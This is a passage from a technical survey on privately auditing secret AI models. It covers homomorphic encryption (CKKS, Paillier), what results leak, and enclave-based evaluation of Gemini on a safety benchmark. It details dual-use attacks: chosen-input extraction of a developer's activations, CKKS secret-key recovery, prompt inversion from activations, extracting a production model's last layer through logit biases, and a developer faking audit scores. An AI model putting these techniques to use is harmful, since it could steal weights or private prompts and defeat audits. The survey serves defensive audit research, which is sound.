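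The auditor could also run the network itself, using weights that the developer has encrypted. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation by encrypting only the neurons that matter most for a model's accuracy. The client multiplies the encrypted neurons' outputs by a random value, sends them to the model's owner for decryption, then removes the random value. The method cut time and memory by up to 97% in tests on image classifiers. But most of the weights remain readable, so a developer that wants to keep its whole model secret could not use this method.

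### Replacing activation functions with polynomials

Xie and colleagues proposed removing the exchanges by replacing each activation function with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. They proved that a polynomial can approximate any network with continuous activation functions as closely as desired, provided the network's inputs stay within a bounded range.

The difficulty is that the degree of the polynomial grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer uses a polynomial of degree d, a network with l layers is a polynomial of degree d^l. For example, ten layers that each use squaring give degree 1,024. Xie and colleagues therefore suggested training a shallow, wide network to imitate a deep one before encrypting anything.

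Some of the same researchers later built CryptoNets, a small network designed for encrypted inputs. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy but took 250 seconds, as Ren and colleagues note.

### How CKKS multiplies two encrypted numbers

CKKS hides data with small random errors. Its security rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker sees many linear equations in a secret list of numbers, but each equation is slightly wrong. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but here it magnifies the errors until the answer is useless. CKKS uses a more compact version, Ring-LWE, in which the secret and the equations are polynomials with N coefficients.

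A ciphertext is a pair of polynomials (c0, c1). The key holder decrypts it by computing c0 + c1 s modulo a large number Q, where s is the secret key. The result is the message plus a small error. Adding two ciphertexts adds their messages. Multiplying them gives

(c0 + c1 s)(d0 + d1 s) = c0 d0 + (c0 d1 + c1 d0)s + c1 d1 s^2.

The developer can compute the coefficients without knowing s, but the result has a third part, multiplied by s^2. In advance, the auditor supplies an evaluation key, which contains an encrypted copy of s^2. With this key, the developer can turn the three parts back into an ordinary pair without learning s.

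CKKS packs N/2 numbers into separate slots of one ciphertext, or 32,768 numbers when N = 65,536, and one operation acts on all of them. Unlike in Paillier, each slot can be multiplied by a different number. Evaluation keys also let the developer rotate the slots, which shifts every value by the same number of places.

Rotation lets the developer multiply a matrix by an encrypted vector. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the vector is (5, 6). The developer multiplies the vector by the main diagonal, (1, 4), which gives (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product.

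The developer also has to convert its weights to polynomials before it can multiply them. Fan and colleagues found that this conversion took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix multiplication in each layer. Their system, Themis, reuses the converted weights for several ciphertexts and ran the whole model 4.5 times faster than THOR's method.

**Rescaling.** CKKS stores fractions as whole numbers with a common scale, often 2^40. Multiplying two numbers at that scale gives a result with a scale of 2^80. The scale also grows in Paillier, where only the key holder can round the result back. In CKKS, the developer can divide the encrypted result by about 2^40 without the key holder, but this shortens the modulus Q by about 40 bits. After enough multiplications, Q is too short for another one.

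**Bootstrapping** restores a long modulus. The developer runs a form of decryption under encryption, using an encrypted version of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext of nearly the same numbers. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrap takes 18.8 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. In CKKS, bootstrapping adds a little error. In BFV, BGV and TFHE, its purpose is instead to remove noise that builds up with each operation and would eventually make decryption fail.

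### Polynomials for softmax and SiLU

A polynomial follows a function closely only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x^2/2 approximates e^x well near zero. At x = 0.1, it gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimal places. At x = −10, it gives 41, but e^−10 is about 0.00005. A wider range or a smaller permitted error requires a higher degree, and therefore more multiplications in a row.

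Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest score from every score first, which keeps the exponentials small. Finding the largest score under encryption would require comparisons, so Fan and colleagues instead subtract a fixed number, chosen in advance to be at least as large as any score they expect. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax result, so this causes no error as long as the scores stay in range.

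They then divide the scores by a power of 2 so that a short polynomial can approximate the exponential, and undo the division with the identity

Softmax(2x)_i = Softmax(x)_i^2 / Σ Softmax(x)_j^2.

For example, if the shares for two tokens are 0.25 and 0.75, their squares are 0.0625 and 0.5625. Dividing both by their sum, 0.625, gives 0.1 and 0.9. Softmax would produce these same shares from scores twice as large. Each repetition doubles the scores again. The division requires another polynomial, which approximates the inverse square root.

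Outlier activations make these ranges much wider. Fan and colleagues reduce the outliers by rotating the activations, which spreads a large value over many coordinates. They build the rotation into the weights in advance, so it adds no computation under encryption. An earlier system, Sylph, also puts a fixed public token in front of the prompt, so that the largest outliers occur at a token nobody needs to encrypt.

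The developer has to choose the ranges before it receives the secret prompts. Fan and colleagues took the most extreme values in sample texts and widened the range by a factor of 1.2. Two large collections of ordinary text had similar ranges, but the researchers warn that other inputs may not. An auditor's prompts may be unusual, especially if they contain triggers for hidden behaviour. If a value falls outside the range, the result may be badly wrong, and the developer can't see that this has happened. The auditor should first test the encrypted version with similar prompts that it is willing to reveal, and compare the answers with the original model's.

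### Deeper computations need larger parameters

With Paillier, a 3072-bit key gives the same security and the same ciphertext length whether the parties add two numbers or a million. The sum only has to stay below the modulus n. In CKKS, the parameters depend on how many multiplications must be done in sequence.

Each multiplication uses up part of the modulus Q, so a deeper computation needs a longer Q. But a longer Q makes the secret key easier to find, because the random errors become smaller relative to Q. To keep the same security, the parties must increase N roughly in proportion to the length of Q.

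HELIX needs very few multiplications in a row and uses N = 8,192 with a 200-bit modulus. *Cachemir* (2026), which runs language models under encryption, uses N = 65,536 with a 1,763-bit modulus. Both provide 128-bit security. A ciphertext contains two polynomials, so it takes up about 0.4 MB with HELIX's parameters and up to 29 MB with *Cachemir*'s. A *Cachemir* ciphertext holds eight times as many numbers but is about 70 times as large.

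Bootstrapping keeps the parameters from growing further. At one precision setting, the SiLU polynomials that Fan and colleagues used had an average degree of 64. Computing such a polynomial takes at least six multiplications in a row, or 192 over 32 layers. At 40 bits per multiplication, SiLU alone would need a 7,680-bit modulus without bootstrapping. For 128-bit security, N would then have to be about eight times as large as in *Cachemir*, since it is normally a power of 2.

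Even for inner products, which need no such depth, lattice-based schemes are usually faster than Paillier. In *Scalar Product Lattice Computation for Efficient Privacy-preserving Systems*, Rahulamathavan, Dogan and colleagues (2020) report that their lattice-based protocol is at least 100,000 times faster than Paillier at 128-bit security and sends a sixth of the data. Their protocol handles vectors of zeros and ones, so the advantage may differ for 16-bit activations.

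### Which steps take the most time

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private transformer inference and concluded that non-linear steps dominate the overhead. These steps require the most successive multiplications under homomorphic encryption, or the most rounds of messages in interactive protocols. Timings for Llama-3-8B do not show this pattern. In the layer that Fan and colleagues measured, multiplying by known weights took 64% of the time, while normalisation, softmax and SiLU together took 9%. In *MOAI* (2026), multiplying by the first two feed-forward matrices took 12.2 of the 26.9 seconds per layer for a single token, and SiLU took 0.8 seconds.

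Part of the difference is that the weight matrices of Llama-3-8B are much larger than those of the older models in most of the 62 systems. Non-linear steps also use up the available multiplications, which makes bootstrapping necessary, and that work is counted elsewhere in the timings. These steps rule out Paillier without an interactive protocol, but making them faster would not by itself make encrypted language models fast.

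### Encrypted inference in 2026

For years, researchers mostly tested encrypted inference on BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights that classifies text but doesn't write it. THOR took about ten minutes to run it under encryption on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. You et al. ran the same method in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU, mainly by organising the computation better. Their version took 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 4.9 seconds on eight.

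The next table gives times for Llama-3-8B with 128 encrypted tokens. All the systems use CKKS, and the developer's machine does the whole computation without exchanging messages with the key holder.

| System | Type of GPU | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's method, adapted to Llama | H100 | 1,652 s | |
| Themis | H100 | 366 s | |
| TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |
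| Sylph | RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | 20 s |

TurboFHE computes the model as Sylph does but automatically plans how to divide the work between GPUs. The error in the final activations was about 0.035% of their size, which is small enough for most comparisons an auditor might want to make.

These times cover reading the prompt, not writing an answer. That is enough for a multiple-choice benchmark, where the auditor needs only one token per question. At TurboFHE's speed, running 1,000 questions of up to 128 tokens through a model of 8 billion weights would take about 26 hours on one H100 or seven hours on eight, which is practical.

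A longer answer requires another pass through the network for every token. *Cachemir* reduces the work by storing the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens, as ordinary language models do with unencrypted ones. But each token must be chosen before the model can compute the next. The easiest solution is for the auditor, who holds the key, to decrypt the logits, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. This takes one exchange per token instead of one per activation, but it gives the auditor all the logits, which a developer may want to withhold.

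The developer could instead choose the token under encryption. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) adapts a standard sampling method so that it needs only additions, multiplications and rotations. The method draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token at which the running total of probabilities passes that number. A small error in CKKS can shift the choice to a neighbouring token, so it matters which tokens are next to each other in the vocabulary. As of October 2026, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) found no earlier published system that selected a token under encryption and fed it back into the model.

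### Larger models

Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model in their review had 13 billion weights, a record that had stood since 2024, while public models had passed a trillion. They used published timings to estimate how long larger models would take to complete one pass, which generates one token.

| System and setting | Published, 7–13 billion weights | Estimate, 70 billion | Estimate, 405 billion |
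|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a trusted dealer, excluding preparation | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee: two parties, hybrid | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption only, average over 32 queries | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS: one query at a time | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

SIGMA and NEXUS, the two fastest systems in the table, are less suitable for an auditor and a developer than their times suggest. SIGMA needs a third party to prepare random keys, which would total about 1.4 terabytes per query for a model with 70 billion weights. The lower time for NEXUS applies only if the auditor sends many prompts together, which an auditor with a large benchmark could do.

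The systems make such different assumptions that they are hard to compare. Das and colleagues considered only one pair directly comparable, out of 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems. Most of the systems also assume semi-honest parties.

The estimates for homomorphic encryption already look too high. NEXUS took 28 minutes for one query with a model about the size of Llama-3-8B, which TurboFHE ran in 94.5 seconds on a single H100. If TurboFHE's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take just under four minutes on eight H100s, and a trillion-weight model about 53 minutes. These figures assume that the GPUs have enough memory and that the method still works at that size, which nobody has shown. Many of the largest models send each token to only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. Choosing the experts requires another comparison,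 and the developer must not see the result if it depends on a secret prompt.

CKKS inference does not automatically protect the developer's weights, either. The developer keeps them on its own machine, but the small error in an encrypted result can depend on them. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't address this dependence. A developer in task B would need to hide it by adding enough random noise to the result. The auditor must also be careful about sharing decrypted results, because a known attack on CKKS can recover the secret key from their exact values.

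### What Anthropic's lattice findings mean for these schemes

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE problem. CKKS, BFV and BGV are based on Ring-LWE, and several new NIST standards use Module-LWE. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sees no real-world risk to today's security. CIRG agreed that the attack is far from practical. For the smallest parameters in the NIST standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best known attacks.

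The new attack's running time grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and c is a constant. This is much slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers had expected. The NIST standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more polynomials. CKKS usually uses a single large polynomial and increases n, called N above, for deeper computations. Increasing n is also what most increases the new attack's advantage over older ones.

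CIRG's statement does not discuss homomorphic encryption, so its estimates for the NIST standards can't simply be applied to CKKS. The attack still takes longer as n increases, and nothing in the statement suggests that anyone could use it against CKKS now. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. If they do, increasing N may no longer make up for a longer Q, and schemes with very large N could need new parameters before the NIST standards do.

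Anthropic found no improvement in attacks that run on ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, which don't use polynomials. CIRG mentions work by others that slightly speeds up ordinary-computer attacks on structured lattices. Moving encrypted inference to unstructured lattices would avoid both problems, but those lattices are less efficient, and CKKS gets its thousands of slots from the polynomials.

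The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are unrelated to these lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is reassuring for lattice-based cryptography in general, but CKKS is not one of those standards and uses very different parameters.

For prompts that must stay secret into the late 2030s, CKKS still looks safer than Paillier, because known quantum attacks on well-chosen lattice parameters are much further from being practical than factoring a Paillier modulus. An auditor that expects to reuse its prompts for that long should choose CKKS parameters above the 128-bit level, even though this requires a larger N or more frequent bootstrapping.

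## What the result reveals, and what a dishonest party can do

Every protocol described so far ends with one party decrypting an answer, which reveals something about the other party's numbers. An auditor that enters its real data learns little beyond the one similarity score it gets back, but it can learn much more by entering numbers chosen to extract information.

### Reading a Gram matrix through the CKA protocol

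In the protocol for linear CKA, the auditor encrypts its Gram matrix and gets back the sum of the products of matching entries. A dishonest auditor can instead encrypt 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else, and get back a single entry of the developer's matrix, or twice that entry if the position is off the diagonal. No real model has a centred Gram matrix like that, but the developer can't tell, because an encrypted 0 looks like any other ciphertext.

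With 500 prompts, reading the matrix one entry at a time would take 125,250 runs, but large multipliers let the auditor read many entries in one run. Suppose three of the developer's entries are 42, 305 and 8. If the auditor encrypts 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 at those positions, the answer is 8,305,042, which contains all three. A 3072-bit plaintext has room for about 190 entries of 16 bits, so about 660 runs would reveal the whole matrix. The developer's part takes seven minutes per run, or a little over three days in total.

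The matrix shows how the activations for all 500 prompts lie relative to one another, apart from their overall scale. It doesn't show individual neurons, but the auditor could use it to compute the CKA score between the developer's model and any other.

Private probes expose even more, because an auditor can encrypt powers of 2 instead of real probe weights and read about 190 activations from each answer. At that rate, 22 false probes would reveal all 4,096 activations for a reply, and an auditor could plausibly ask to use that many.

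Luo and colleagues describe the same weakness in SealCall, where a controller compares an AI agent's actions with encrypted reference vectors. A controller that submits vectors, each with a single non-zero entry, can recover the references from the similarities. With 16 references of 256 entries each, this would take 256 queries and about 45 seconds of scoring. They accept this weakness because they trust the controller. To protect the references from the controller, they suggest a protocol that returns only an agreed result, such as the final prediction.

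### Range checks, noise and query limits

The developer can require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that each ciphertext contains a 16-bit number without revealing the number. This rules out large multipliers and keeps the answer less than 50 bits long, so it can't contain more than about three of the developer's entries. The auditor can still submit a matrix with a single 1, because 0 and 1 are valid 16-bit numbers.

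If the auditor learns only whether the score passes a threshold, each run reveals at most one bit. Without a range check, the auditor can still find an entry over repeated runs by trying different multipliers and seeing which ones push the score over the threshold.

| Protection | Most that one run can reveal | Fewest runs to read the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 190 entries | 660 |
| 16-bit range check | About 3 entries | 42,000 |
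| Threshold result only | 1 bit | 2 million |

The developer can also add noise to the score. If the parties need the score to only two decimal places, a random error of about 0.002 does little harm. In a 500 by 500 matrix scaled to length 1, a typical entry is also about 0.002, so noise of that size would hide much of its value. But the auditor could use a large multiplier to make the entry stand out from the noise, or repeat the query and average the noise away, so noise works only with a range check and a limit on the number of runs.

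An honest comparison takes one run per layer, so a strict limit on runs would barely affect an honest auditor. The limit should apply to each prompt as well as to each set of prompts. Otherwise a dishonest auditor could replace one prompt out of 500 and start again.

### Solving for the other party's embeddings in HELIX

In HELIX, the client receives much more than a score. To fit its linear map, it decrypts the cross-covariance C = Z_B^T Z_A, where Z_B is the table of its own embeddings and Z_A is the provider's. The client knows Z_B, so C gives it linear equations whose only unknowns are the provider's embeddings.

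Suppose there are two texts. The client's vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the provider's embeddings are single numbers, 3 and 5. The cross-covariance then has two entries:

- 1 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 8
- 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 5.

The client sees from the second entry that the provider's number for the second text is 5. The client subtracts this from 8 to get 3 for the first text.

For N texts, the client can multiply both sides of the definition of C by Z_B, which gives

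Z_B C = (Z_B Z_B^T) Z_A.

The matrix in brackets has N rows and N columns. It has an inverse exactly when the client's N vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only if N is no larger than the number of entries in each vector. In that case,

Z_A = (Z_B Z_B^T)^(−1) Z_B C,

and the client has the provider's embedding of every text. CKKS adds a small error, which grows if some of the client's vectors are nearly dependent on others.

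If there are more texts than dimensions, many different tables Z_A would give the same C, so the client can recover only the part of the provider's embeddings that it can predict linearly from its own. Gorbett and Jana fitted their public-data maps on tens of thousands of texts, far more than the number of dimensions in their embeddings, so the exact solution doesn't apply there.

In a typical audit, where an auditor and a developer might compare layers of width 4,096 on 500 prompts, the cross-covariance gives the auditor all of the developer's activations for those prompts. The parties should therefore use the protocol based on Gram matrices.

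Even with many texts, a provider has to be careful about what it returns:

- **Batches.** Gorbett and Jana process the texts in small batches. The provider must add up the batches before returning anything, because the client could solve each small batch separately.
- **Repeated fits.** If the client fits one map on public texts and another on the same texts plus 128 new ones, it can subtract the first cross-covariance from the second. This leaves the cross-covariance for the 128 texts alone, which it can solve.
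- **The constant term.** A complete map also adds a constant vector. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the client could compute it after obtaining Z_A in a further encrypted transmission, but that would give the client every embedding. The averages of the provider's columns are enough.

A dishonest client can get the provider's embeddings without solving equations. In each column of the table it encrypts, it puts a 1 in the row of a different text of its choice and 0 in every other row. A single run with 1,536 columns then returns the provider's embeddings of 1,536 texts, however many texts the two parties use.

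A client could also recover the provider's whole classifier with 1,537 chosen queries, because HELIX returns a score for every class. Gorbett and Jana suggest returning only the predicted class, but did not implement this.

Gorbett and Jana's leakage test covers a different risk. A provider may add some private texts to the public ones when fitting the map, and someone might then try to tell from the map whether a particular text was used. Gorbett and Jana trained 200 maps, half with a chosen text and half without it, and then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using features such as the maps' norms and singular values. The classifier was right 53.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They also estimate that with 67,000 texts, no classifier could beat guessing by more than about 1.6 points, although their formula leaves out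 an unknown constant.

This is reassuring about the private texts, at least for the one text tested. But neither the test nor the estimate covers a client that solves for the provider's embeddings. Gorbett and Jana leave it to future work to formally measure what the map reveals.

### Recovering prompts from activations

Someone who obtains activations may also be able to recover the text that produced them. In tasks A and C, both parties already know the prompts, so this matters only if the developer adds hidden instructions before the prompts. It matters much more if the parties compare activations from real users' conversations.

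*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It also describes an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from one layer's activations at every token position. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so an attacker can try each token in the vocabulary until the activations match. The attacker then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 12.8 million trials.

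The attacker needs the model's weights for these trials. In task A, an auditor with a copy of the advertised model has those weights if the developer is really running that model.

The activations at the last position alone are in principle enough to identify the prompt, but the SipIt paper leaves an efficient exact method for that case to future work. Approximate recovery is easier. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs a prompt's meaning from a single activation vector of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The researchers made 2.68 million training examples by running prompts through the public model and recording the vectors.

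*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) searches for text whose last-layer activations in GPT-2, an older open model, match a given set, and concludes that these activations are "as sensitive as the original text". A developer should therefore give activations from users' conversations the same protection as the conversations themselves.

### Extracting a model's last layer from its outputs

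Outputs can reveal a model's weights as well as its prompts. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the activation vector has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every list of logits is a linear combination of the same 2,048 columns of W.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to extract information from commercial models. They collected a list of logits for each of many random prompts. Once they had more lists than the model's width, each new list was a weighted sum of earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. The number of linearly independent lists therefore gave the width. A standard matrix factorisation then gave W multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

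OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. They compared the four tokens' log-probabilities with that of the first choice, subtracted the bias, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

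| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because of the non-linear steps between them.

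Running the model under encryption does not prevent this attack. In task B, the auditor may decrypt all the logits to choose each token, which gives it more information than any commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of. For a model of width 4,096, about 42 answers of 100 tokens each would be enough to extract the last layer.

The attack also works with only part of the vocabulary, as long as that part has more tokens than the width. If the developer always reveals scores for the same 500 tokens and no others, the auditor can't find a width of 4,096 this way.

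OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers suggested several defences, including noise, a ban on using biases and log-probabilities in the same query, and extra random components that make the model look wider than it is. They were less enthusiastic about query limits, because a provider would have to track every user's queries and one attacker could open many accounts. Limits are easier to enforce for a developer that deals with a single known auditor.

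Providers may not have fully closed the gap. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer offer the specific queries the attack used, and proposes changing the logits slightly to hide the width. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still letting users set token biases and see the top token's log-probability. A user can then raise another token's bias until it becomes the top token, and work out its log-probability from the bias.

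The two papers may be describing different queries. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that the attack works with biases alone, using 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Removing the most efficient queries would therefore increase the number the attack needs without stopping it.

Log-probabilities can also reveal a hidden prompt, which is the main subject of *Better Language Model Inversion*. *PTP* (2026) reviews several ways to recover hidden prompts, including one that needs only the model's text answers.

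### Why sharing CKKS results can reveal the key

The previous attacks use the correct answer to a calculation. With CKKS, a decrypted answer also contains a small error, which can reveal the secret key.

In task B, the developer produces the final ciphertext (c0, c1), and the auditor decrypts it with its secret key s by computing c0 + c1 s modulo Q. If the auditor shares this result, the developer can subtract c0 and divide by c1 to get s.

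For example, suppose we use ordinary numbers modulo 101, the key is 7, and the ciphertext is (74, 20). The auditor computes 74 + 20 × 7 = 214, which is 12 modulo 101. If the developer learns the 12, it can recover the key by computing 12 − 74 = −62, which is 39 modulo 101, and dividing 39 by 20 modulo 101 to get 7.

The decrypted result contains both the message and the error, so anyone who sees it has an exact equation for the key. Li and Micciancio recovered keys within seconds from the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS (*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, 2021). Their attack also worked after common calculations such as means and variances. A semi-honest party can carry it out.

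This is a serious risk for an auditor, because auditors usually discuss their findings with the developer. A developer that recovers the key can decrypt all the secret prompts. The attack uses the full list of decrypted numbers at close to full precision. A benchmark score rounded to a whole percentage contains far too little information for this, but a file of decrypted logits that the auditor sends to support a finding could be enough.

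The remedy is to add random noise to a result before sharing it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022) that this works if the noise is large enough to hide the worst possible error. They calculate that full 128-bit security requires about 75 bits of noise, or 45 bits under a slightly weaker definition that they consider adequate. HELIX stores numbers at a scale of 2^40, so even 45 bits of noise would obscure its results. Its client can keep the results to itself, but parties that need to share them would need larger parameters.

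Using less noise is risky. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, by Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, describes an attack on the OpenFHE library, which based its noise on the average error. An attacker can choose a calculation with a much larger error. For example, adding 100 copies of the same ciphertext multiplies its error by 100, while adding 100 independent ciphertexts typically produces only about ten times the error of one. The attack recovered the key from a single shared result.

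OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* states that the default settings allow at least 128 shared results from the same or related ciphertexts, but without a proof of security, which requires a separate mode. The notes also warn that the library's inner-product function can leave extra information in other slots of the ciphertext. A developer that uses this function to compute a probe reading should multiply those slots by zero before returning the result, or the auditor may see more than the reading.

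Microsoft advises users of its SEAL library that homomorphic encryption is probably not reasonable when several private data owners want to compute together. The advice is too pessimistic for a single inner product between two parties, but it is a fair warning about relying on standard software to protect both parties.

### Why Paillier avoids this attack

Paillier decryption returns exactly the number in the ciphertext, with no error that depends on the key. Li and Micciancio proved that for exact schemes, seeing the result of a known calculation on known inputs doesn't help an attacker, who could have computed it alone. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* also explains that the attack on CKKS does not affect schemes with exact decryption. The auditor can therefore share a Paillier result without adding noise to protect the key.

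A developer who doesn't do the agreed calculation can still use the result to learn the auditor's data. Suppose the auditor sends an encrypted probe and later tells the developer the readings. Instead of computing a reading, the developer could blind one of the encrypted weights and return that. The auditor would decrypt it, mistake it for a reading and announce the weight. After 4,096 such replies, the developer would know the whole probe. Announcing only a conclusion based on many replies is safer.

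### Invented answers and substituted models

A dishonest developer can skip the calculation. In the CKA protocol, the developer has the auditor's public key, so it can encrypt any score it chooses and return that. If the auditor decrypts 0.97, for example, it has no way of telling that the developer made the score up. In task C, the developer could invent a harmless probe reading in the same way.

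An auditor that holds the advertised model can catch invented answers. It knows what the developer's Gram matrix should be, so it can encrypt random numbers instead of its own matrix and calculate roughly what answer to expect. A developer that doesn't use the right activations can't produce that answer, because it can't read the random numbers.

Comparing models under encryption does not catch a developer that runs the advertised model only during audits, because the activations it submits are then genuine and the comparison is correct. Encryption hides the numbers each party enters but does not verify where they came from.

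Checking is harder still when the auditor has no copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines a similar problem in decentralised training, where participants' computers exchange text written by their models. If all the participants have the same model, each can run the text it receives through its own copy and check whether every token was among the 50 most likely. If the random seed is also public and the machines produce bit-identical results, they can check the text exactly. If the models differ, each participant would need a copy of everyone else's, which the paper describes as infeasible. An auditor of a secret model also lacks the copy needed for these checks.

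### What a commitment to the weights would have to prove

A developer can commit to its weights by publishing a cryptographic digest of them. The digest doesn't reveal the weights, but it fixes them, because the developer can't later find different weights with the same digest. The digest should include a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could compute the digests of well-known open models and check whether the developer was using one of them.

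The digest alone does not show that the developer used those weights. Gorbett and Jana note that protecting HELIX against malicious parties would require checks on the ciphertexts and zero-knowledge proofs. For an encrypted comparison of activations, the developer would have to prove that:

1. the digest belongs to the model that the auditor wants to check, for example the version it tested before release
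2. the activations come from running the agreed prompts through all the layers up to the one being compared, using the committed weights
3. the developer followed the agreed rules for leaving out outliers, centring, scaling and rounding
4. the returned ciphertext is the result of combining those numbers with the auditor's ciphertexts, plus any agreed noise.

The second step is by far the largest, because it covers billions of multiplications, while the others cover only the comparison. It also requires the parties to agree on the exact arithmetic, because a proof that allows for small differences between machines lets a dishonest developer change the numbers slightly.

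All four proofs together would still cover only the agreed prompts. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would have to link the replies they receive to the same digest. It could commit to each reply when sending it, and the auditor could later pick some at random and ask for proof that the committed weights produced them. The auditor could also send some requests as an ordinary customer to check that the developer has not left replies out of the record. The developer would not know in advance which replies it would have to prove, so using a cheaper model for a large share of requests would be risky.

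## Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as alternatives

Encrypted comparison hides each party's numbers but does not show that the developer used the right model. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can both provide evidence that the developer did. An enclave can also run a whole network on secret prompts at close to normal speed.

### How two parties share an enclave

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key whenever an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

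Trask and colleagues explain how a developer and an auditor can use one enclave together:

1. The parties agree on the software, from the operating system to the test program. One of them starts the enclave. That party can also switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. **Measurement.** As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a digest of it.
3. **Attestation.** Each party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the digests and a public key newly created inside the enclave. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.
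4. Each party checks the signature and compares the digests with those of the agreed software. If they match, the developer sends its weights and the auditor its prompts through encrypted connections that only the enclave can decrypt.
5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases only the agreed result.

A digest is useful only if the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same digest. Even then, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out, attestation proves what code the machine loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct.

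Trask and colleagues also let the parties hide sections of their code, provided that those sections call only functions on an approved list. These functions do ordinary calculations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and can't send data out of the enclave.

The program inside an enclave works on unencrypted numbers, so it can compute minimums, softmax and anything else that Paillier can't. If it also runs both parties' models itself, the auditor can't submit an invented Gram matrix to extract the developer's entries, and the developer can't make up a score.

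### The Gemini evaluation

In 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret benchmark inside an enclave. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the replies. OpenMined provided the software. Singapore's AI safety institute carried out a second test with its own prompts.

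The AILuminate test ran in Google's cloud on one Nvidia H100 GPU and a processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 Nvidia article, not their own test. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time.

They also acknowledge several gaps in the protection:

- Gemini's code uses proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions, and accepted this.
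- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same digest, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

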